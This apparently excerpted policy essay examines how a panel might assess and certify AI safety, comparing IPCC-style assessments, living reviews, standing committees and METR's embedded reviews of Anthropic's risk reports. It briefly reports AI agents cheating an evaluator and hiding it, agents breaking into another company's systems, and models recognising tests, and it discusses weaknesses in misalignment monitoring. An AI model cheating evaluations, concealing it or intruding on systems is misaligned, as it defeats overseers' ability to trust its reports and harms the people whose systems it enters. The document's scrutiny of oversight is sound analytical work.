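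Some of the figures had changed a great deal. AR6 estimated that, from the start of 2020, people could emit about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Forster and colleagues estimated that 130 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2026, which would last a little more than three years at the current rate of emissions. Emissions since the start of 2020 account for roughly 250 billion tonnes of the difference, and improved estimates account for the rest. A government still using the AR6 figure would think almost four times as much remained.

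The group can work this fast because it has turned some of the IPCC's judgements into formulas. For human-caused warming, it runs the three methods used in AR6 and averages their central estimates. The "likely" range is the narrowest range, to the nearest tenth of a degree, that covers the 5th to 95th percentiles of all three methods, so the group doesn't have to debate its width when new data arrive.

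However, scientists cannot learn when to abandon a formula just by applying it. Forster and colleagues do not try to cover as much as an IPCC report or consider fundamentally different approaches. They report that the Earth's energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet is gaining heat, has risen by 40% since AR6, which is more than they would expect. Possible explanations are measurement errors, changes in clouds, an underestimated effect from falling air pollution, or a climate more sensitive than scientists thought. If the climate is more sensitive, the carbon budget is probably too large, because its formula uses AR6's estimate of how much warming each tonne of CO2 causes. Experts would have to weigh these explanations, as they do in a full assessment.

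An AI panel could update test scores and the success rate of attacks on safeguards in the same way, and METR already does this for time horizons. The panel could not use a formula to decide whether a method that controls today's systems would control a superintelligence. Its formulas would also need replacing sooner than the climate ones, because AI benchmarks, unlike thermometers, go out of date.

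### The cost of asking repeatedly

Suppose a panel asks every quarter whether developers have shown that a safety method works, and lifts the ban the first time the answer is yes. Even if the method were useless, the panel would have a new chance each quarter to mistake a lucky result for proof that it works.

Statisticians can calculate how fast this risk grows. Take a method with no effect and a standard test that has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. Researchers repeat the test on all the data so far each time an equal batch of new data arrives. After k batches, the test statistic is:

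Z_k = (X_1 + X_2 + … + X_k) / √k

Each X is the result of one batch, measured in standard deviations, and varies only by chance. The test gives a false positive whenever Z_k is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Over five looks, the chance of at least one false positive is 14.2%, in line with the commonly quoted 14%. It would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%, if the looks were independent, but each look reuses all the earlier data, so false positives tend to occur together. The correlation between look j and a later look k is √(j/k), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth.

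| Looks | Time needed at one look per quarter | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 5.0% |
| 2 | 6 months | 8.3% |
| 5 | 15 months | 14.2% |
| 10 | 30 months | 19.3% |
| 20 | 5 years | 24.8% |

A quarterly panel would repeat its test ten times in the 30 months that the IPCC's 1.5°C report took. *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis* points out that a false positive is eventually certain if testing never stops. These figures count errors in both directions. A panel that tested only for safety, at the same 5% level, would run a slightly lower risk of about 13% after five tests.

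The usual correction is to demand stronger evidence at each look. With five planned looks, lowering the threshold from 5% to about 1.6% every time keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Researchers can also start with a very strict threshold and relax it later, from about 0.1% at the second look to 4% at the fifth. Trial sequential analysis, the most common version for meta-analyses, works roughly this way. Researchers first estimate how much data they need for a reliable answer, then accept an earlier answer only if the result is exceptionally strong. Natarajan and colleagues list three other methods and report that none has proved best in every setting.

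A panel with no end date would have to spread its 5% over an unlimited number of looks. It could allow 2.5% at the first look and halve the threshold at each one after that, but by the tenth the threshold would be about 0.005%. Other schedules lower the threshold more slowly, but all of them make it harder for the panel to recognise a method that works.

Natarajan and colleagues explain that a correction is unnecessary if a living review only summarises the best current evidence, but can matter if a result triggers a decision. A certifying panel would need the correction because its "yes" would lift the ban.

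The table is only a rough guide to AI, because a panel would be weighing many kinds of evidence rather than repeating one test. The real risk could be higher, because each quarter's evidence would partly concern new models. The looks would then overlap less, and the risk after five of them would move towards 22.6%. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* describes a further problem: researchers may look at the current result before deciding whether to run another study. Developers could do the same, paying for more tests when the panel seemed close to a yes.

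The simplest protection is for a panel to search for new evidence every month and publish what it finds, but vote on certification only once a year. It could still report a new danger at any time, since a false alarm would only prolong the ban.

### Using AI to write the assessment

AI could take over much of the screening that wears authors out. Natarajan and colleagues describe one test in which GPT-4o kept every study that people later judged eligible and, in a simulation, reduced the screening work by 65% to 85%. In another, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus independently extracted data from studies. They agreed on 87% of items, and 94% of those shared answers were correct. All three models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current tools should do better.

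Faster reading would not remove every delay, though. Cochrane published almost all the COVID-19 reviews submitted before October 2021 within three months, but it published none of the later ones that quickly, largely because it had reorganised its editorial work. At the IPCC, governments would still need time to comment and to agree on a text.

Whether people would trust the result is a separate question. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, describes four futures for the IPCC. These are thought experiments rather than forecasts, and they differ in how widely society accepts AI and how much of the work AI does by itself.

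| Scenario | Attitude to AI | Who directs the work | Main consequence for the IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | Acceptance | Mostly AI | Agents update draft chapters and authors check them |
| Superior truth machine | Acceptance | People | Outsiders publish rival assessments written with AI |
| Anticipatory resistance | Wariness | People | Overloaded authors avoid tools that could help them |
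| Public backlash | Hostility | Mostly AI | Any use of AI damages the report's legitimacy |

The rival assessments, which Buck and colleagues call "shadow versions", would be a particular nuisance for a certifying panel. A company that failed to get a certificate could use AI to write a more favourable assessment from the same studies and publish it within days.

*Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, an expanded article by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, adds that governments using American or Chinese AI to prepare for approval sessions may get results shaped by those countries' technology. This would matter more for a panel on AI, because the United States and China would have the most at stake in its answer.

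Climate scientists can use AI without assuming their conclusions, but a panel that relied on AI to judge whether AI was safe would already be trusting the kind of system it was meant to assess. In 2026, agents cheated an evaluator at OpenAI and then tried to hide it, which is a reason not to take that trust for granted. A model could also mislead the panel unintentionally if its developer had trained it to view the developer's methods favourably. Asking a second model would help less than it seems to, because models trained in similar ways can share mistakes.

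These risks are manageable where people can check the work. Reviewers of one screening tool checked a sample of the records it had rejected and found no errors, and a panel could run the same check every month. The panel could also use older models whose weaknesses researchers know well. No such spot check exists for paragraphs that weigh conflicting evidence about superintelligence, so the panel's members would have to write those themselves.

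### A text that governments can cite

Governments need to know which text they have agreed to. Buck and colleagues think that by the end of the decade, replacing cyclical assessments with "living evidence databases" may look inevitable. But they warn that this could conflict with the IPCC's main function of giving negotiators a stable account of the science that they don't have to argue about. An official chatbot might give two policymakers subtly different answers to the same question.

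Numbered versions solve part of the problem, since a law or treaty could cite a specific one, but publishers have not agreed on a system. According to Heron and colleagues, the medical journal The BMJ uses one permanent identifier for all versions of a living review, while the publisher PLOS issues a new one for each major update. A panel would have to choose a rule at the start to prevent disputes over which version was in force.

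Governments could not approve every version, since the IPCC's eight-week government review would take up most of a quarter. They could instead approve the question, the protocol and the formulas once and let scientists apply them, much as Forster's group applies the methods of AR6. That would work for test scores and other measurements. But the judgement that superintelligence is safe would still need a fixed text, and the living assessment would start to diverge from that text as soon as governments had agreed to it.

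## The case for standing technical committees

Governments sometimes need an answer to a single question, such as whether a new model can get past a particular safeguard. A report on the whole field would help them little. A standing technical committee is a permanent expert body that answers such questions, on request or every year. Its founders choose the members, write the rules and negotiate access to evidence in advance, so the committee can start work as soon as a question arrives.

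The IPCC has to repeat much of this preparation for every report. For the special report on 1.5°C, scoping and assembling a team took eleven months. A standing committee would save most of that time.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals, has long had a standing technical committee called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The panel reports to governments every year and contributes to full assessments every four years. It usually answers questions from governments' annual autumn meeting in time for talks the following summer. A similar committee on AI could work alongside a slower assessment and answer questions within months. Even that might be too slow for a question about a specific model, since the developer could replace the model in the meantime.

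### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No AI body has a mandate like the Montreal panel's. The nearest equivalent is METR, which has repeatedly reviewed the safety claims of one company, Anthropic. The company publishes Risk Reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) says the latest report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals nobody intended) from very low to low.

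On 20 October, METR published its review of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

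METR's reservations matter more for certification than its verdict. Its main reason for agreeing with Anthropic was limited capabilities, which a superintelligence would by definition not have. A panel certifying one would have to rely on safeguards and alignment training, in which METR had much less confidence.

The review also became outdated quickly. It judged the risk as of July, and on 9 November, 20 days after METR published it, Anthropic released new top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. More capable models would weaken METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low.

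Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report. METR examined far more evidence, including extensive internal data from Anthropic, for a second review, which covered the same report's section on AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

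METR can work faster when it asks for less. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, 29 days after the report's date. It had also reviewed a revised version that it received nine days before publication. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. It ran a few tests of its own and otherwise relied mostly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. A committee that had to approve every release could probably keep up, but only by trusting the developer for most of its evidence.

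### A cryptographic result judged in two weeks

The fastest outside review in this period concerned mathematics. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, which included a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem behind two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards and recommended that people continue to adopt them.

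Anthropic had shared the results with several of the group's members on 16 November, so the assessment took two weeks. The US standards agency, NIST, followed on 3 December with its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), which said that NIST had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST was judging its own standards, so CIRG's agreement was useful support.

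Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes CIRG as a newly formed panel of 21 experts, so its speed is better evidence for giving experts early access than for keeping a committee in place for years.

The dates below show how much longer METR's reviews took. They are only roughly comparable, because METR may have received some of Anthropic's reports earlier or later than listed.

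| Subject | Reviewer | Anthropic's results or report | Review published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on lattice cryptography | CIRG | 16 November | 30 November | 14 |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | METR | 11 February | 12 March | 29 |
| Misalignment of the July models | METR | 14 August | 20 October | 67 |
| Automated research by the July models | METR | 14 August | 5 November | 83 |

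### Why some questions take longer

CIRG could work quickly partly because a computer had already checked the proofs. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers had them verified in Lean, a language in which software confirms that each step follows from the previous ones. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. But the reviewers could concentrate on what resources the attack would require in practice instead of searching pages of argument for a hidden mistake.

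That question had a clear answer. Leaving out smaller factors, CIRG gives the attack's running time as:

n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component of the lattice, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed and n grows, the number of operations the attack needs rises much more slowly than cryptographers had expected, which makes the result important in theory. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become more secure by increasing k. CIRG estimated that breaking the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

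CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Anthropic itself said, according to Newsroom America, that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Two weeks were therefore enough to judge the existing attack but not the attacks that might follow, even with a complete proof and a fixed standard.

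Whether a system is safe is a question about the future, and nobody can write the answer as a theorem for a computer to check. The misalignment case in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, on matters such as whether the models could act covertly and whether safeguards would limit the harm if they tried. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models and its tests of their alignment.

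Anthropic judges that each of these arguments makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are independent enough that a mistake in one would not undermine the others. But Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would make its tests of the current models less reliable, as well as its experience with earlier models, which came partly from tests. A reviewer therefore has to judge how much the arguments overlap, and competent reviewers could reasonably disagree.

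Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). No settled methods exist for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less time checking companies' claims and more time producing evidence. That work is slower, and a standing committee would not speed up the experiments.

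A committee could still answer narrower questions that bear on safety. It could establish within weeks whether a published attack defeats a safeguard, or whether a model has crossed a capability threshold that governments set beforehand. It could reject a claim that the safeguard always works after one successful attack, but could not confirm the claim even after many failed ones.

### Assessors inside the companies

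METR's first reviews depended on what Anthropic chose to send. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, a place to work and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact types of sensitive information that it defined in advance, and it decides what falls under those definitions.

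OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An assessment delayed past the next release might be accurate but no longer useful.

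METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what more access can add. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It published a week after the work finished, so nearly all of the time went into collecting and analysing evidence.

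The extra access showed that what Anthropic told the public differed from what it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August Risk Report described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who read only the public report would have been more confident than Anthropic was that research had not doubled in speed.

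But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence before publication, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't evaluate it themselves.

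Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods because publication could help attackers. A committee could assess such findings only if its members had permission to see them, and then it could not show other scientists why it had reached its conclusion.

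This is a serious problem for a certificate, because the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "broad scientific consensus", and a broad group of scientists cannot agree on evidence that only six people have seen. They could at most agree to trust those six. Cotra argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and reach their own view, partly so that they can tell good evaluators from lenient ones. A committee with confidential access could settle facts for a certifying panel, but it would need to publish enough for other experts to test its reasoning.

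### The European panel's alerts

Committees like METR depend on companies' cooperation, whereas the European Union has created one by law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can have up to 60 members under the European Commission's rules. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the law's criteria for systemic risk.

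After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission is not obliged to do any of this, so the panel can prompt an investigation but cannot ban anything.

The panel can issue an alert on incomplete evidence because it needs only a reasoned suspicion. That standard would be far too low for certifying superintelligence as safe, but it could be enough to make governments re-examine a certificate. A committee with this power might be most useful after certification, when new evidence could come from any model or laboratory and governments would have little time to respond.

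### Whether a small committee can speak for a field

A standing committee is fast partly because a small group can agree quickly. CIRG had 21 members, and there were six METR staff at Anthropic. But if 21 cryptographers agree that an attack is impractical, their agreement is convincing mainly because other cryptographers can check the calculation. A finding that superintelligence is safe would depend much more on judgement, so people would reasonably ask who chose the experts and whether another 21 would have reached the same answer.

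One way to reach more scientists would be to use a conference they already attend. In *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, take on the task of forming a consensus, starting with pilots that draw on the IPCC's experience. Bommasani argues that many organisations produce evidence about AI and a few have begun to synthesise it, but none has this task. Bommasani anticipates and rejects the objections that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is outside the conference's role.

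After a committee published its answer and the evidence for it, the organisers of NeurIPS could poll attendees on whether they agreed. The vote would test whether a consensus was broad, which no committee can establish by itself. But the conference meets once a year, and many of the researchers who attend work for AI companies. Because the vote would include people who stand to gain from building superintelligence, the organisers would have to report the results separately for researchers with and without ties to developers.

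### Ties to the companies

Small committees are also easier for a company to influence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It takes no money from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers a form of payment. Gyges also objects that $10 million of METR's funding came from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

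METR's published findings are evidence against the simplest version of this charge. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the report's February edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The October review was nearly as critical, and in November METR told readers about the redactions. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published any of this.

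Still, none of these reviews could stop Anthropic from releasing a model. A committee that could stop a company from building superintelligence would be under much greater pressure, and METR's record does not show how such a committee would cope. Gyges points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and this objection is harder to answer. Anthropic has pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the government and do not need the bank's permission to stay.

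Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should help it grow, but more staff would not make it more independent. Governments could fund assessors publicly or through a levy on developers, give them a legal right of access, and move them between companies every few years. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments should treat that proposal as one submission among several, because Anthropic has an interest in how its own examiners work.

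Using several evaluators can also make results hard to compare if their methods are inconsistent, as Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out at an October conference. She also warned that evaluators who test only a model can miss the effect of the surrounding software, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A standing committee could set common methods for all the companies it assessed, but it would need to revise them often, because developers can easily train models for tests they know well.

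### Governments without a seat

Even an independent committee might have little influence abroad. METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all American, and other governments would see only redacted material. China would have little reason to accept such a committee's finding that an American superintelligence was safe, or that a Chinese one was not. The EU panel has a firmer legal basis, but only within the EU. Poorer countries, which already struggle to take part in the IPCC's slow reviews, would have even less time to respond to a committee that answered in two weeks.

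Adding seats would help, though it would slow the work somewhat. The United Nations panel on AI already has members from many countries and could appoint a technical committee of its own. But the companies would have to let people from rival countries see their most sensitive work, and the American government might forbid it.

Governments without a seat on a committee have less to worry about when they can check its answers themselves. Anthropic published its lattice proofs, so any country with competent mathematicians can run the proof checker and repeat CIRG's cost estimate without trusting CIRG. Governments could agree to let a small committee settle questions that can be checked this way, and keep a larger panel for questions that depend on judgement.

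## How old the evidence would be under each option

Every option, from a full IPCC assessment to a two-week committee review, produces a text that gets older while governments rely on it. A short calculation puts them all on the same scale. It uses three quantities, all in months:

- g is the gap between a report's evidence cut-off and its publication.
- T is the interval between one report and the next.
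- D is the doubling time of AI capability.

On publication day, the newest evidence in a report is g months old. By the time the next report replaces it, that evidence is g + T months old. If governments are equally likely to need the report at any moment in between, the average age of the evidence they use is:

A = g + T/2

Dividing the age of the evidence (A) by the doubling time (D) gives its age in doublings. The two values of D used here, four and seven months, are the ends of the United Nations panel's range, which comes from the time horizon on software tasks.

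### A full IPCC cycle

Carbon Brief lists the last two Working Group I reports, on physical science, under September 2013 and August 2021, so T is 95 months. The IPCC based the second one on publications available by 31 January 2021, so g is about six months. The average age is:

A = 6 + 95/2 = 53.5 months

That is 7.6 doublings if the doubling time, D, is seven months and 13.4 if it is four. Just before the next report came out, the evidence would be 101 months old, or 14 to 25 doublings.

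After 7.6 doublings, the best models could complete tasks about 200 times as long as they can now, and after 13.4, more than 10,000 times as long. The lower figure is the better guide for such a long period, because a doubling time of six to seven months fits METR's data since 2019, while the four-month pace fits only the data since 2023.

The pandemic makes little difference to this result. The IPCC had planned to publish in April 2021, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* on the report. The average age would then have been 51.5 months. The current cycle should be somewhat quicker. Under all four timetables that Bomzan lists, Working Group I would report in April or May 2028, giving an average age of about 46 months.

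### The faster options

The IPCC published its special report on 1.5°C about five months after the evidence cut-off. The International AI Safety Report is an example of an annual report. DSIT (2025), Britain's science ministry, announced the first edition on 29 January 2025, and the second came out about a year later, on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), used evidence published before December 2025, so the gap between cut-off and publication was two months.

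For the committee option, the gap between the date assessed and publication comes from METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment claim. The review covered the risk from the company's models as of 15 July and came out on 20 October, about three months later. Nobody has yet run a quarterly rolling assessment of AI, so both inputs for the quarterly option are assumptions.

| Option | g (months) | T (months) | Age of evidence (months) | Age in doublings (D = 7 to D = 4) |
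|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC Working Group I | 6, observed | 95, observed | 53.5 on average | 7.6–13.4 |
| Two-year special report, produced once | 5, observed | none | 5 at publication; 17 a year later | 0.7–1.3; 2.4–4.3 |
| Special report repeated every two years | 5, observed | 24, assumed | 17 on average | 2.4–4.3 |
| Annual report | 2, observed | 12, observed | 8 on average | 1.1–2.0 |
| Annual report with two evenly spaced updates | 2, assumed for updates | 4, assumed | 4 on average | 0.6–1.0 |
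| Quarterly rolling assessment | 2, assumed | 3, assumed | 3.5 on average | 0.5–0.9 |
| Three-month committee review, produced once | 3, observed | none | 3 at publication; 15 a year later | 0.4–0.8; 2.1–3.8 |

The evidence in an annual report is slightly newer on publication day than the evidence in the committee review. But governments can ask a committee for an answer when they need one and use it straight away, whereas they may need the annual report in the eleventh month after publication. If they keep relying on the committee's answer, it takes only five months for its evidence to become as old as the annual report's is on average.

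The row for two updates describes an ideal, in which the updates come at equal intervals and cover everything. Bengio's team published its 2025 updates late in the year, and each covered only part of the subject. When the intervals are unequal, the average age becomes:

A = g + (T₁² + T₂² + …) / (2(T₁ + T₂ + …))

The formula squares the intervals because governments are more likely to need the report during a long interval, when the evidence also gets older. The team covered capabilities in January 2025, in October and the following February, at intervals of 259 and 111 days, so the second term is 107 days, or 3.5 months. Adding a gap of two months gives an average age of 5.5 months for evidence on capabilities. The average was 6.2 months for safeguards, which the team updated only in November, and eight months for societal resilience, which neither update covered. The two updates reduced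 the average age of the evidence on capabilities and safeguards by two to two and a half months. Ideal updates would have reduced it by four months on every subject.

The evidence in a rolling assessment can also be much older than the figure in its row. Cochrane's living review of e-cigarettes came out in January 2025 and again in November, using searches that ended more than eight months before publication. With T at about ten months, its evidence is about 13 months old on average, older than the evidence in an annual AI report.

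### Where the age comes from

Almost 90% of the evidence's average age in the Working Group I example comes from the interval between reports. If the IPCC had published on the day of the evidence cut-off, with no final government review or approval session, the average would have fallen only from 53.5 to 47.5 months. Halving the interval instead would have cut it to about 30 months. The approval session took 12 days, so dropping only line-by-line approval would have cut the average by less than half a month.

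Governments still affect the age of the evidence by setting the timetable. The last IPCC report on mitigation appeared in April 2022, and under the competing timetables the next would appear between September 2028 and July 2029. Choosing the later date would add five months to the average age of the old report's evidence over the wait for the new one. If the delay came after the cut-off for new research, the new report's evidence would also be ten months older at publication.

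For the fastest options, the gap matters more than the interval. In the quarterly assessment, the gap accounts for two months of the 3.5-month average age. Cutting a month from the gap lowers the average age by a full month, twice as much as cutting a month from the interval. The IPCC still has more to gain from shortening its interval, because it has 95 months to cut there and only six in the gap. No panel can eliminate the gap, because tests take time too, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a new model's time horizon.

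Even a short gap can matter. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was completed on 5 December 2024, eight weeks before publication. In those weeks OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought was out of reach. He added a note at the front asking readers to keep in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had become more capable since the report was written. The assessments themselves did not take o3 into account.

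The IPCC figures also understate the age of the evidence, because they count from the deadline for journals to accept a study. Researchers had to submit their studies 19 months before the Working Group I report came out, and 11 months before the special report on 1.5°C. Bengio's team doesn't follow this rule, but an AI panel that did would rely on experiments at least that old.

### Questions that governments fixed years earlier

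A report can contain recent evidence and still answer old questions. Governments agreed the timetable for AR6 in September 2017. If that is roughly when they settled what the reports would cover, the Working Group I report was answering questions 47 months old when it appeared, although its newest evidence was only six months old. Using 47 in place of g, and 81 months for the wait until May 2028, the average age of the questions is:

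47 + 81/2 = 87.5 months

This scoping delay would seriously weaken a panel on AI, because a risk that nobody had listed would have no chapter and no authors. A report published in December 2026 after a 47-month delay would be based on questions from January 2023, about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Governments probably would not have asked then about AI agents that break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

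Publishing more often does not keep an assessment current if its questions stay the same. A rolling assessment could publish new answers every quarter to questions written in 2023. The panel's scientists would need permission to add questions themselves. Bengio's team has this freedom, and it added a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in the eight months between its interim report and its first full edition. The United Nations panel used the same freedom to choose OpenAI's agents as the subject of its first brief.

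Governments would have reason to limit that freedom in a certifying panel. If scientists could add new conditions for safety at any time, opponents of superintelligence could keep adding them. In one compromise, scientists could investigate any risk they chose, and governments would decide which findings could block a certificate.

### What a doubling measures

Converting months into doublings of task length makes the options easier to compare, but a doubling doesn't mean that the danger has doubled. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has steps that all represent the same amount of improvement, so two doublings are not necessarily twice as much progress as one.

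Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

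Outside that range, each doubling was a fairly even step, so doublings should be roughly comparable for current models, whose horizons are many hours long. They are less comparable with doublings from a few years ago. METR puts the horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes, so part of the rapid growth since then took place in the easy range.

Danger can also rise faster than task length. AI first succeeded against the UK AI Security Institute's small test network only eight months before it defeated the hardest one, and task length doubled just once or twice in that time. An annual report could therefore be only two doublings out of date and still describe hacking abilities that were no longer the main threat.

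Errors in the horizons themselves matter less here. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, but if every model's horizon rises by the same proportion, the number of doublings between them stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time by making those tasks look shorter than they are.

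### If the trend changes

The doubling time may already be shorter than four months. METR's figure for models since 2024 is 89 days, which would make the evidence behind an annual report 2.7 doublings old on average, compared with 2.0 in the table. In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. That estimate used a different measure, but if growth in the time horizon sped up as much, the doubling time D would fall from four months to two, and the annual report's evidence would be four doublings old on average.

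Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But METR said that it and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

A ban would instead lengthen the doubling time. Nobody knows by how much, but 24 months is a useful test because it is far above the current range. For each option, the table shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow over a period equal to the average age of the evidence.

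| Option | Average age (months) | D = 4 | D = 7 | D = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC Working Group I | 53.5 | 10,600 times | 200 times | 4.7 times |
| Special report every two years | 17 | 19 times | 5.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Annual report | 8 | 4.0 times | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Annual report with two ideal updates | 4 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Quarterly rolling assessment | 3.5 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

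The options rank the same in every column, because dividing all the ages by the same number doesn't change their order. With a doubling time of 24 months, however, the faster options differ much less. Going from an annual report to a quarterly assessment would reduce the growth the panel missed from about 26% to 11%, which may not be worth exhausting the authors and adding chances of a false positive. A panel on a full IPCC cycle would still miss more than two doublings.

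Governments could also use the formula to choose an interval. Suppose they wanted the evidence to be no more than one doubling old on average. They would then need:

T ≤ 2(D − g)

With a gap of two months, the panel would have to report at least every four months if D were four, every ten months if D were seven, and every 44 months if D were 24. With the IPCC's gap of six months, the panel could take three years between reports if D were 24. If D were four, it could not meet the standard at all, because the evidence would already be one and a half doublings old on publication. Final review and approval add little to the age of the evidence in a seven-year cycle, but they would matter a great deal if D were four.

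One doubling is an arbitrary standard, and governments would have to choose the interval before they knew how well a ban was working. A secret project, or a country outside the ban, could keep the true doubling time short while the permitted AI systems that the panel studied barely changed. Governments would be safer starting with an interval that suits a four-month doubling time and lengthening it once they had good evidence that progress had slowed everywhere.

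## What a certificate would cover and when it should lapse

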